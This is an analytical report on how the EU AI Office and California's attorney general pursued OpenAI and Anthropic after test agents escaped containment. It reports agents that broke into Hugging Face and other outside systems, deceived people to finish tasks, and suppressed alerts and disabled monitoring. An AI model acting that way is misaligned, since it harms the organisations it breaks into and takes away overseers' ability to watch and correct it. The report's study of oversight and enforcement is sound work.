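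The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the office had asked developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of released models. The office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published a training-data summary or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright.

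She named no recipients, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among those left out. A Commission spokesperson said in September that the Commission was in close contact with both, but did not say whether either had received a formal request (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

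In October, the Commission demanded information from both companies after the cyberattacks by their agents, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), published on 9 October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

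In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not announced a finding that either company broke the law.

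#### Does the act cover testing?

A case over the break-ins would have to overcome the act's exemption for research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that the act doesn't cover the break-ins because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The act gives the Commission's side some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release or use. The exemption also seems a poor fit for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. It is a much better fit for the unreleased research model behind most of that attack. No court has ruled on the question.

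#### What the silence shows

The Commission has announced no compulsory evaluation, Article 93 order, interim measure or fine. How strongly this suggests that a power hasn't been used depends on the power. A large fine would be hard to hide, because the company could challenge it in court and might have to tell its investors. A fine within four months would also be surprising, because the procedure takes time. The absence of fines therefore doesn't show that companies are complying or that the office is lenient.

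The Commission can make requests and carry out evaluations without the public knowing. Article 91 doesn't require it to announce a request, so there may be more than the known ones. The evidence is better for OpenAI and Anthropic. The spokesperson's statement implies that, by early December, the Commission had not compelled either company to open a model for evaluation. It also confirms that both companies replied, but not whether they replied on time or in full.

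EU officials have some access to the newest models. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had earlier offered the agency access to a Mythos model, and there is no sign that the Commission used Article 92 to obtain access to Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Officials may learn a great deal from the tests, but the tests don't show what would happen if a company refused access.

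### The AI Office's capacity

About 40 of the AI Office's roughly 140 staff work in its AI safety unit. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies, so the unit has at best slightly more than one person per provider. The true ratio is probably lower, because nobody has published a full list of providers. But only a few providers have models with systemic risk, and the unit can concentrate on those.

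Besides models, the office supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

Outside help makes up for some of the shortage. The Scientific Panel has experts in evaluation, cybersecurity and measuring training compute. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. But most of its members have jobs at universities or other organisations, so they can't replace full-time staff in a long investigation. The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise on testing models. The Commission plans a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity by the end of 2026, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. The platform's stated purpose is to find out how critical industries can use AI safely,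 rather than to check whether providers comply.

### Should dialogue come first?

The European Commission (2026) prefers to start with dialogue and use its formal powers only when that isn't enough. This makes sense for a small office, because engineers can clear up a misunderstanding in an afternoon without the lawyers, deadlines and confidentiality arguments that a formal case involves. Sparing cooperative companies from formal requests also gives others a reason to cooperate.

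Critics worry that the office will never find out whether its powers work. In an open letter to EU leaders, three nonprofits (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the Commission to follow up its requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines. As Uuk summarises their reasoning, the most demanding duties rely on what providers say about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results. Lawfare adds that if early dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the office doesn't want a confrontation.

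The exchange with OpenAI and Anthropic supports the critics' view more than the Commission's. The companies cooperated, but the office found their documents inadequate. It demanded more about three months after the attack on Hugging Face, and in December it was still assessing the answers. A formal request in August might have shortened the process, though the office had only just gained the power to send one.

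The office also can't learn through dialogue whether it could handle a model's weights securely, find qualified experts quickly or overcome a provider's objections. Discovering such problems in a planned evaluation would be better than discovering them in an emergency. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk even if the provider has been helpful, so it wouldn't have to accuse anyone first. A first evaluation needn't end the dialogue with that provider.

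### How the Commission enforced the Digital Services Act

The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some idea of how long an AI case might take. That law began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X that December and issued preliminary findings in July 2024. It fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening the case.

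Two of the three breaches involved disclosure. The Commission found that X had failed to keep a proper public archive of its advertisements and had obstructed researchers' access to public data. It also found that X's use of blue check marks for "verified" accounts was misleading. The EU's courts can review these findings.

The case shows that the Commission will penalise a powerful American company for withholding information, but it also suggests that a fine could take a long time. If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, it would impose a fine at the end of 2028. X's case may have been unusually slow or contentious, but according to Lawfare, none of the early proceedings under the law led to a fine in its first year. More fines have followed, including one of €200 million for the shopping platform Temu in May 2026 (Eunews, 2026).

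An AI case could well be harder to prove. Researchers knew when X denied them data, and anyone could look at its advertising archive, but most of the equivalent evidence about a frontier model is inside the company. The Commission also had a larger staff for platform cases, with years of experience in competition law. Those officials can sometimes investigate AI products directly. In January 2026, they opened an investigation of X over sexually explicit images made with its Grok chatbot, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But the platform law covers harm on X's service, and wouldn't help the Commission find out how a developer contains its agents during a test.

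## Investigations, lawsuits and penalties in the United States

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, while the European Commission was still questioning the company about the same events. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards, and that it misled people about its precautions. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on these claims.

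The case appears to be the first major American lawsuit over how a frontier developer tests its models. The state brought it under two laws much older than SB 53, California's frontier disclosure law.

### The California investigation

Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI. The company began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charitable assets, so his office spent about a year and a half examining its restructuring plan. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the concessions he obtained, including a promise to prioritise safety. The agreement was binding and required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a report by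 Politico.

By early September 2026, Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He was also watching whether other AI companies complied with state law. According to Shopifreaks, the areas he named were consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights.

On 30 September, Attorney General Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The attorney general can use such a subpoena to demand documents or testimony before suing anyone. SB 53 gives the state no general right to question developers, so Bonta had to use a power that applies to all businesses. He sued 47 days later.

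### What the state alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase meaning that it believes them but doesn't claim first-hand knowledge.

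Bonta mainly argues that the attack was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new security flaws and might deceive people to finish a task. He says the company still removed the safeguards it puts on its public models, ran the tests in an environment the agents could escape, and "ignored or missed" signs that they had escaped. The state blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety.

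OpenAI's own publications support parts of this account, but other parts depend on evidence that only the company and the state have seen.

| Allegation | What the public already knows | What the state still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI missed warning signs | OpenAI described alerts on 27 June and 5 July, before the attack | That a careful company would have stopped the tests |
| OpenAI tested models without their usual safeguards | OpenAI says it switched some off | That this was reckless, since testers may need to see what an unrestricted model can do |
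| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI has published some of the cases | What OpenAI counted, and how serious the other cases were |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | OpenAI's statements are public | Which statements were misleading when OpenAI made them |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | The two sides' competing descriptions | What the state asked for and what OpenAI withheld |

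The second allegation is probably harder to prove than it looks. Testing a model with every safeguard on would show what ordinary users can do with it, but not what might happen if someone removed the safeguards. Regulators want companies to run tests with safeguards off. The state's stronger argument is that OpenAI should have built a secure enough environment before running one.

#### More than 80 losses of control

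According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had made public at most about a third of the total.

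The two figures may not be comparable. OpenAI might count an agent that briefly got around an internal restriction as a loss of control, even if it never reached anyone else's computers. Bonta has described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents, which could suggest that the others were similar. The complaint's introduction describes several serious ones, including intrusions into a code library and a foreign government's health database, but not the dozens of others.

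The figure of 80, which the state obtained by investigating OpenAI, is still useful as a rough denominator for the company's public disclosures. But OpenAI supplied the figure, so it leaves out any incident the company missed.

#### A "smattering" of information

The state says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Those messages contained only general descriptions of selected incidents. At a press conference, Bonta also complained about the missing details (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

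OpenAI says it has engaged "constructively" with the office. Both descriptions could be sincere. Companies often argue over the scope of a subpoena and hand over documents in batches, and 47 days isn't long for an investigation of this size. But if OpenAI had already counted more than 80 incidents, it presumably had some record of them, so it's harder to see why it couldn't give the state a list.

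The lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get one. In discovery, the stage in which each side must give the other relevant evidence, Bonta's lawyers can demand internal records and question employees under oath. If OpenAI objects, a judge can decide what it must hand over and penalise it if it refuses. OpenAI can still ask the court to keep sensitive material from the public.

### OpenAI's response

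OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said in a statement that since July it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, and set up a process for finding and disclosing further cases (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

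OpenAI is right that other developers have had similar failures. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their agents had entered outside systems. OpenAI might use these disclosures to argue that the whole field underestimated the danger, though they could equally suggest that the danger was well known. They don't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

The company's list of remedies is similarly weak because most of the steps came after the attack, and the lawsuit is largely about what OpenAI did and said before it. The steps are more relevant to what a court should order now, since a judge may see less need to supervise the company if it has already fixed its test environment.

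The state has also cited OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Boone reports that Bonta cited the company's disclosure that agents inside OpenAI had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, as well as its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Although a cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that publishing less is safer, it would be odd if disclosing a problem first protected a company from a lawsuit, and OpenAI can point to the same publications as evidence that it wasn't trying to hide the problem.

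### Why the case does not depend on SB 53

The complaint's caption cites only California's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisances. The introduction doesn't mention SB 53, and news reports describe claims only under those two older laws.

| Law | What it covers | Who can sue | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A large developer's breach of its disclosure duties or its own safety framework | Attorney General only | Up to $1 million per violation |
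| Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers; private parties who lost money, though not for penalties | Up to $2,500 per violation, changes to business practices, return of money |
| Public nuisance | Interference with rights that a community shares | Public officials; private parties who suffered special harm | An end to the nuisance, sometimes at the defendant's expense |

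The omission is striking because the introduction comes close to alleging a breach of SB 53. It accuses OpenAI of failing to "comply with its own internal policies" and of making misleading statements about its safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Bonta may have had good reasons to rely on the older laws. It's unclear whether the research model behind most of the attack was large enough for SB 53 to cover it, and a Cal OES official had already said that the attack fell below the reporting threshold. An internal security policy may not be part of the published framework. SB 53 also excuses a misleading statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can avoid most of those arguments and ask for an order that changes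 how OpenAI tests its models, a remedy SB 53 doesn't expressly provide.

SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of almost any other law as an "unlawful" practice, so the state can argue that OpenAI broke SB 53 even if the state seeks no penalty under it. The court might then have to interpret SB 53. Bonta could also ask to add a claim later, or bring a separate case.

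If he does neither, the first big American case against a frontier developer will leave the disclosure law's main questions undecided by a judge, including how closely a company must follow its framework and whether OpenAI's model reports needed the risk tiers that the Midas Project says are missing. Companies would learn that they can be sued for careless testing, but not whether they can be sued over a model report that has too little detail.

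SB 53 could still be useful, because what companies publish under it can become evidence in a deception case. If a company promises secure testing in its framework, the state can compare that promise with what the company did. But Bonta could have sued over the attack even if SB 53 had never passed, so the suit is weak evidence that disclosure laws lead to enforcement.

#### The public-nuisance claim

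The nuisance claim is the more novel of the two. Californians have used this kind of law against harms such as pollution, in which one source hurts many people. The attack on Hugging Face was serious, but Xinhua reported the company's finding that the intruders reached only five customer datasets.

Bonta therefore relies heavily on possible future harm. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) reports that the complaint cites the danger to power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and banks. Bonta argues in the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". A court may agree that repeated escapes threaten everyone who uses the internet, but it may also decide that such a widespread risk is a matter for legislators.

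### What a violation costs

SB 53 allows a penalty when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or does not follow its own framework. The penalty can be up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is. Only California's Attorney General can sue for it.

The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A single penalty at the maximum would be 0.01% of that, or about 13 minutes of revenue. Europe's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue, and 3% of OpenAI's revenue for that quarter would be $300 million.

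The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 doesn't specify. If the Midas Project is right about the missing risk tiers, a court might find three violations, one for each model report, and impose up to $3 million. It might instead count each tier missing from the three categories for which OpenAI defined tiers, find nine violations, and impose up to $9 million, about two hours of OpenAI's revenue.

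How the court counts violations matters much more in the November lawsuit, because the Unfair Competition Law's limit of $2,500 applies to each violation by each defendant. The table shows the maximum penalty if the court held both defendants liable for every violation.

| What the court counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each admitted loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
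| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each Californian who saw a misleading statement (an invented figure) | 1 million | $5 billion |

The last line is an extreme case, but California courts have reached large totals this way. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. The allegation that OpenAI misled the public could therefore lead to far larger penalties than the allegations about its tests.

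#### Costs beyond the penalty

Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the alleged violations. There may be little profit to give up, since OpenAI reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter.

An order to change its practices could cost OpenAI much more than a fine. The company earns roughly $109 million a day, so an order that held up 1% of its business for a day would cost more than the largest penalty for one SB 53 violation. A requirement to test models only in fully isolated environments might slow its research for months. Nuisance cases can also be expensive. In 2014, a California judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion to remove lead paint from homes. An appeals court later narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million.

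The lawsuit also damages OpenAI's reputation. Business customers may hesitate to let its agents into their systems, and evidence from the case could help other people sue. Nobody can reliably estimate the size of these effects. OpenAI's revenue depends on trust, but the company was already publishing accounts of embarrassing incidents before the state sued, so the lawsuit may do little additional damage.

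These consequences weaken the argument that a $1 million limit on fines makes SB 53 meaningless, but they apply mostly to companies whose failures become public. A developer that leaves something out of a confidential filing risks little beyond the fine, which it would face only if the state found out.

#### Penalties so far

California doesn't appear to have obtained any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. Only a court can impose one, which would be hard to keep secret, and none of the news reports on the November lawsuit mentions an earlier case. No other frontier disclosure law has led to a known fine either. The lack of penalties is weak evidence that companies are complying, because SB 53 had been in effect for less than a year and civil cases often take longer than that even when the evidence is good.

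### Cases in other states

Other states have also sued OpenAI, mostly over how its products affect users. Boone counts at least eight states with lawsuits over ChatGPT. The suits allege that the chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Florida's attorney general sued in June, accusing OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving the model.

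These allegations are also unproven, and the cases don't test a frontier disclosure law, but they show that states can act against AI companies without one. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes that the private firm representing Kentucky in a chatbot case helped lead litigation over opioids and social media. A state with few AI specialists can hire lawyers with experience suing large industries.

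Evidence is easier to get in the chatbot cases than in a case about testing, because the people who say a chatbot harmed them can testify and may have saved their conversations. In a case about an internal experiment, most of the evidence is on the developer's computers, and the victims may not know that anything happened to them. Without better disclosure or a subpoena, an attorney general may not know there is a case to bring.

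### California's plans for outside verification

California is also trying to rely less on what developers choose to tell it. Governor Gavin Newsom explained in November that he had issued an executive order in September directing state agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety and risks of AI models. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors, who check whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence and integrity.

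The two laws should make it easier to find a qualified outside checker. The state still needs to require frontier developers to use one, as the November recommendations propose.

The recommendations would also have the state set baseline standards for every AI company, instead of letting each developer set its own. A company could then no longer reduce its legal risk by promising less.

Two other proposals go well beyond disclosure. One would require companies to develop plans for containing and shutting down their models, and outsiders would verify those plans. Under the other, the state could limit recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California describes as an AI model designing its successor "without human input". A company could easily get around that wording by having one employee approve decisions that the AI had effectively made. A workable limit would need to define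 how much human involvement is enough.

Newsom's advisers included Gillian Hadfield, Rob Reich, Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman. The state's Government Operations Agency also consulted Cal OES. Newsom's final term ends in January 2027, so the legislature would have to pass the main proposals and his successor sign them.

#### Objections to mandatory verification

Outside verification costs money, and there may not be enough good evaluators. Europe's AI Office has the same problem. If California requires tests at every stage before it has people who can do them, companies might wait months for approval or pay for superficial checks. Starting with the largest developers would help, as Illinois plans to do with its audits.

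Developers may also raise constitutional objections. xAI has made free-speech and trade-secret claims against California's training-data law, and Sokhansanj, writing for LawAI, argues that companies could use similar arguments against other transparency rules.

Mandatory testing might be easier to defend against the free-speech argument, because letting an evaluator examine a model isn't much like making a public statement. The trade-secret argument could be stronger against testing than against disclosure, since an evaluator may need to see far more than the public does, though strict confidentiality rules would partly address this. Sokhansanj points out that OpenAI and Anthropic complied with the training-data law without suing, so xAI's objections aren't the whole industry's.

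A more basic objection to making policy through lawsuits like Bonta's is that the Unfair Competition Law doesn't specify how an AI company should isolate a test, so OpenAI may learn what the law required only after a judge has decided that it failed. Clear standards would be fairer to companies and more useful to everyone else. This is a good argument for the November recommendations but a weaker defence for OpenAI, because companies in every industry have to take reasonable care even when no detailed rule exists.

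### The case for one federal rule

AI companies sell the same models across the country, and many of the dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, are national. A single federal law could spare developers from filing similar documents with several states. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that can assess threats that California can't. A national regulator could in principle supervise every frontier developer by the same standard, wherever the company is based.

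Congress has not passed a frontier AI disclosure law. According to Barmann, a comprehensive AI bill was still before it as of mid-November, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Legislators have heard about the risks. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them.

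Some politicians have tried to stop the states from regulating AI before a federal replacement exists. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. When supporters tried again that autumn, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 has remained in force.

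The states' case for keeping their laws is strongest while Congress has no rules of its own to replace them, because overriding the state laws would leave companies with fewer duties and nobody new to enforce them. It would be weaker against a federal law with mandatory testing and a well-staffed regulator. The complaint that state rules conflict is also less persuasive for frontier models than for AI in general, since California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds and ask for similar documents.

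The effect of any federal law would depend largely on its wording. If Congress replaced only state rules on frontier disclosure, SB 53 would no longer apply, but Bonta's lawsuit could probably continue because it relies on laws that apply to every business. A broader law that barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models by any means might end the lawsuit too. Companies that want a single national standard would presumably prefer the broader version. It would also take away the power that California used to learn about the 80 losses of control.

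## Which measurements separate real access from paper rights

A government has real access to information if developers tell it things it didn't know, answer its questions fully, and can't easily mislead it. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier suggested that the EU had reached this point when he said on 11 September 2026 that the AI Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", according to Cornelißen. Seven measurements would test that claim and work equally well for California's SB 53.

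| Measurement | Formula | Who could compute it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filing rate | Filings made on time ÷ filings due | Anyone, roughly, for published documents; at best the regulator for confidential ones |
| Checkable share | Required topics with at least one statement that evidence could disprove ÷ required topics | Anyone for published documents, but nobody seems to have done it for the current legal frameworks |
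| Promises kept | Promises kept ÷ promises that came due | Nobody outside the companies, and no regulator is known to record it |
| First-notice share | Incidents the regulator first learned of from a filing ÷ all incidents known by a set date | Only the regulator |
| Answers to formal requests | Questions answered in full ÷ questions asked, and the days each answer took | Only the regulator |
| Claims checked | A count of company claims compared with the model, its logs or staff accounts | Only the regulator |
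| Corrections and penalties | A count of each, and the days from breach to correction | Anyone for court penalties and announced fines; only the regulator for informal corrections |

### Measuring what developers write

Measuring the filing rate requires dated copies of company websites for published documents and the regulator's records for confidential ones. The rate can be misleading because a company can file an empty document on time, and because developers partly decide for themselves what they must file.

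Even Cal OES may struggle to tell which incident reports are late. According to the statute's text on CounselStack, the reporting form must include the date of the incident, but the 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers it. Unless Cal OES also asks for the discovery date, a report filed 60 days after an incident could be on time or up to 45 days late, depending on when the developer discovered the incident.

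The checkable share is the proportion of required topics on which a company says something that evidence could prove wrong. If a company makes a disprovable statement on four of SB 53's ten required topics, its share is 40%. Two people should code each document separately and publish how often they agree.

Counting topics is better than counting sentences, because a company could otherwise raise its score by adding dozens of trivial facts. Shen and colleagues describe a similar risk with training data, where a company could list thousands of sources without saying which ones matter. But a checkable statement can still describe a reckless policy, so this measures honesty more than safety. The nearest existing figures are the SaferAI study's grades for framework quality.

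The share of promises kept is much harder to establish, because most of the evidence is inside the company. Suppose 40 of a developer's promises came due in a year, and outsiders can see that it kept 11 and broke one but can't tell what happened to the other 28. The developer could claim a rate of 92% (11 of 12) by counting only the known outcomes. The true figure could be anywhere from 28% (11 of 40) to 98% (39 of 40), and an honest scorecard would give that whole range.

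A company may also have a perfect record because it promised very little. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Forlini that under SB 53 "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The number of promises should therefore appear next to the share kept. Illinois's auditors will not be able to read the internal records needed for this measurement until 2028.

### Measuring what the regulator learns

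#### First notice of incidents

The first-notice share measures whether a reporting duty gives the regulator new information. If ten incidents are known by the end of a year and the regulator first heard of four through filings, the share is 40%. To calculate it, the regulator needs a dated log of what it learned and from whom, along with a list of incidents reported by the press, researchers and victims.

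The result depends on what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses, but notes that by July 2025 there was no agreed definition for AI. Public databases mostly record tangible harm from released products, so they would miss an agent that escaped during a test and did little damage.

A low share also doesn't prove that developers broke the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that none of the summer's breakouts by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models triggered California's rules. California's share for those incidents could therefore be zero even if every developer complied. It would help to calculate the share both for all known incidents and for only those the law covers. A low share for all incidents but a high one for covered incidents would mean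 that the law is too narrow.

The total unavoidably leaves out incidents nobody has discovered, so a regulator that hears about every known incident may still be missing most of those that occur.

#### Answers to requests

Regulators should report the speed of answers together with their completeness, because a company can reply quickly by leaving things out. They should also include requests that are still open in their figures. If ten companies receive a request, five answer within 14 days, and the rest haven't answered after 60 days, the median time among those that answered is at most 14 days, but only 50% of the companies answered within 30 days.

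The European requests would provide a usable denominator for a response rate, but the sample would be biased. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests, and that the copyright questions were aimed especially at those that had skipped voluntary talks or published no training-data summary. The response rate would therefore mostly describe the less cooperative part of the industry. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions, so counting letters would give short and long questionnaires equal weight.

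Outsiders can only estimate how quickly OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission about the break-ins. dpa-AFX reported the Commission's request on 9 October, and Stanciuc reported in early December that officials were assessing replies. If the Commission sent the request that week, the first replies took at most about eight weeks. Outsiders can't tell how complete the replies were, and the Commission may not know either, since a regulator can't always recognise what an answer leaves out.

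#### Claims checked

The record of claims checked should give the method and result of each check. Testing a model, reading its logs and interviewing staff reveal different problems, so a regulator that relies on one method may miss a great deal. The number of claims checked has no natural denominator, because a company can split one claim into five.

How the regulator chooses which claims to check matters as much as how many it checks. Suppose one in ten of a company's claims is false. If officials check five at random, they have about a 41% chance of finding at least one false claim. They need to check 22 to have a 90% chance. A few claims passing is therefore weak evidence that a company is reliable, and weaker still if the company chose which claims to demonstrate.

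Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking that a company used the data it disclosed and checking that it disclosed all the data it used. The same distinction applies to incidents. It is fairly easy to confirm that a reported incident happened, but confirming that there were no others means searching records for incidents the company hasn't mentioned. Even a high count of confirmed claims therefore doesn't show whether anything was omitted.

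#### Corrections and penalties

Correcting a breach matters more than penalizing it if the aim is to prevent harm, but penalties are much easier to count. The regulator should record when each breach began, when the regulator discovered it, when it acted, and when the company fixed the problem. The regulator needs better detection if breaches go undiscovered for a long time, and may need more lawyers if they take a long time to fix once discovered.

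GovAI recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix failures, with follow-up to make sure they do. These plans and follow-ups would create most of the record. The number of corrections would still be hard to interpret, because it can rise when companies behave worse or when the regulator gets better at catching failures.

### What a year without reports means

A lack of incident reports is easy to misread because its meaning depends on how many incidents developers should have reported. Simple mathematics can show this. All the numbers in this part are illustrative.

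Suppose reportable incidents happen independently at an average of L a year, and developers report each one with probability p. Reports then arrive at an average of Lp a year. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for such events, the chance of receiving no reports in a year is exp(−Lp).

| Average reportable incidents a year (L) | Chance of no reports if developers report 90% | Chance of no reports if developers report 10% | Ratio |
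|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 74% | 11 |
| 0.2 | 84% | 98% | 1.2 |

With three incidents a year, a year with no reports is 11 times more likely if developers hide most incidents than if they report most of them. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after such a year, be about 92% confident that developers hide most incidents. With one incident every five years, a year with no reports should raise that confidence only from 50% to 54%, and it would take 15 such years to provide as much evidence as one year with no reports at the higher rate.

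SB 53 probably belongs nearer the lower row. Its incident categories mostly require a death, an injury or enormous damage, so years may pass without a reportable incident even if agents are regularly breaking into other companies' systems. A lack of reports would be more informative in Europe, where the Commission's guidelines also cover serious cybersecurity breaches. This is another reason to require reports of near misses, which happen more often than disasters, so a company that never reported one would look suspicious much sooner.

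The calculation overstates how informative silence is, because incidents are not independent. One badly designed test can produce several escapes, and the company may report all of them or none. Suppose the three incidents a year arrive, on average, as one batch that the company either reports or hides as a whole. The chance of silence is then 41% with good reporting and 90% with poor reporting, a ratio of only 2.2.

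A bigger problem is that nobody knows L, the number of incidents a year. The chance of receiving no reports in a year is 84% if there are 0.2 incidents a year and developers report 90% of them, but it is also 84% if there are 1.8 incidents and developers report 10%. A lack of reports therefore can't distinguish the two cases, however long it lasts.

Evidence from outside the filing system can be used to estimate p, the share of reportable incidents that developers report. Suppose journalists and researchers discover eight reportable incidents, and the regulator finds that developers had already reported six of them. That suggests p is about 75%. The estimate is probably too high, since companies have more reason to report an incident that outsiders are likely to discover anyway. A random inspection of test logs would avoid most of that bias, but it requires access that SB 53 doesn't give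 Cal OES.

#### A year without fines

The same reasoning applies to fines, except that the delay matters much more. Suppose companies commit five serious violations in a law's first year. A strict regulator would eventually impose fines for 60% of such violations and a lax one for 2%. If only 5% of cases finish within the year, the chance of seeing no fines is 86% under the strict regulator and over 99% under the lax one, so a first year without fines does little to show which kind of regulator it is.

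If 80% of those cases have finished after three years, the chance of seeing no fines for the first year's violations is 4% under the strict regulator and 92% under the lax one. Having no fines by then would therefore be strong evidence of weak enforcement.

The absence of fines would be strong evidence of weak enforcement only if the five violations really happened. If companies averaged 0.2 violations a year, even the strict regulator would have a 91% chance of issuing no fines in the first year. Determining whether companies are obeying the law or getting away with breaking it requires a separate estimate of the number of violations, perhaps from audits of randomly chosen companies.

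The Commission's new powers and SB 53 are both less than a year old, so the lack of fines is so far very weak evidence of anything.

### The European Union and California in December 2026

| Measurement | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Filing rate | Training-data summaries: 80 found and 46 missing by outsiders' count, including late ones. Confidential filings: unknown | Frameworks: every likely developer had one by January. Internal-use summaries: unknown |
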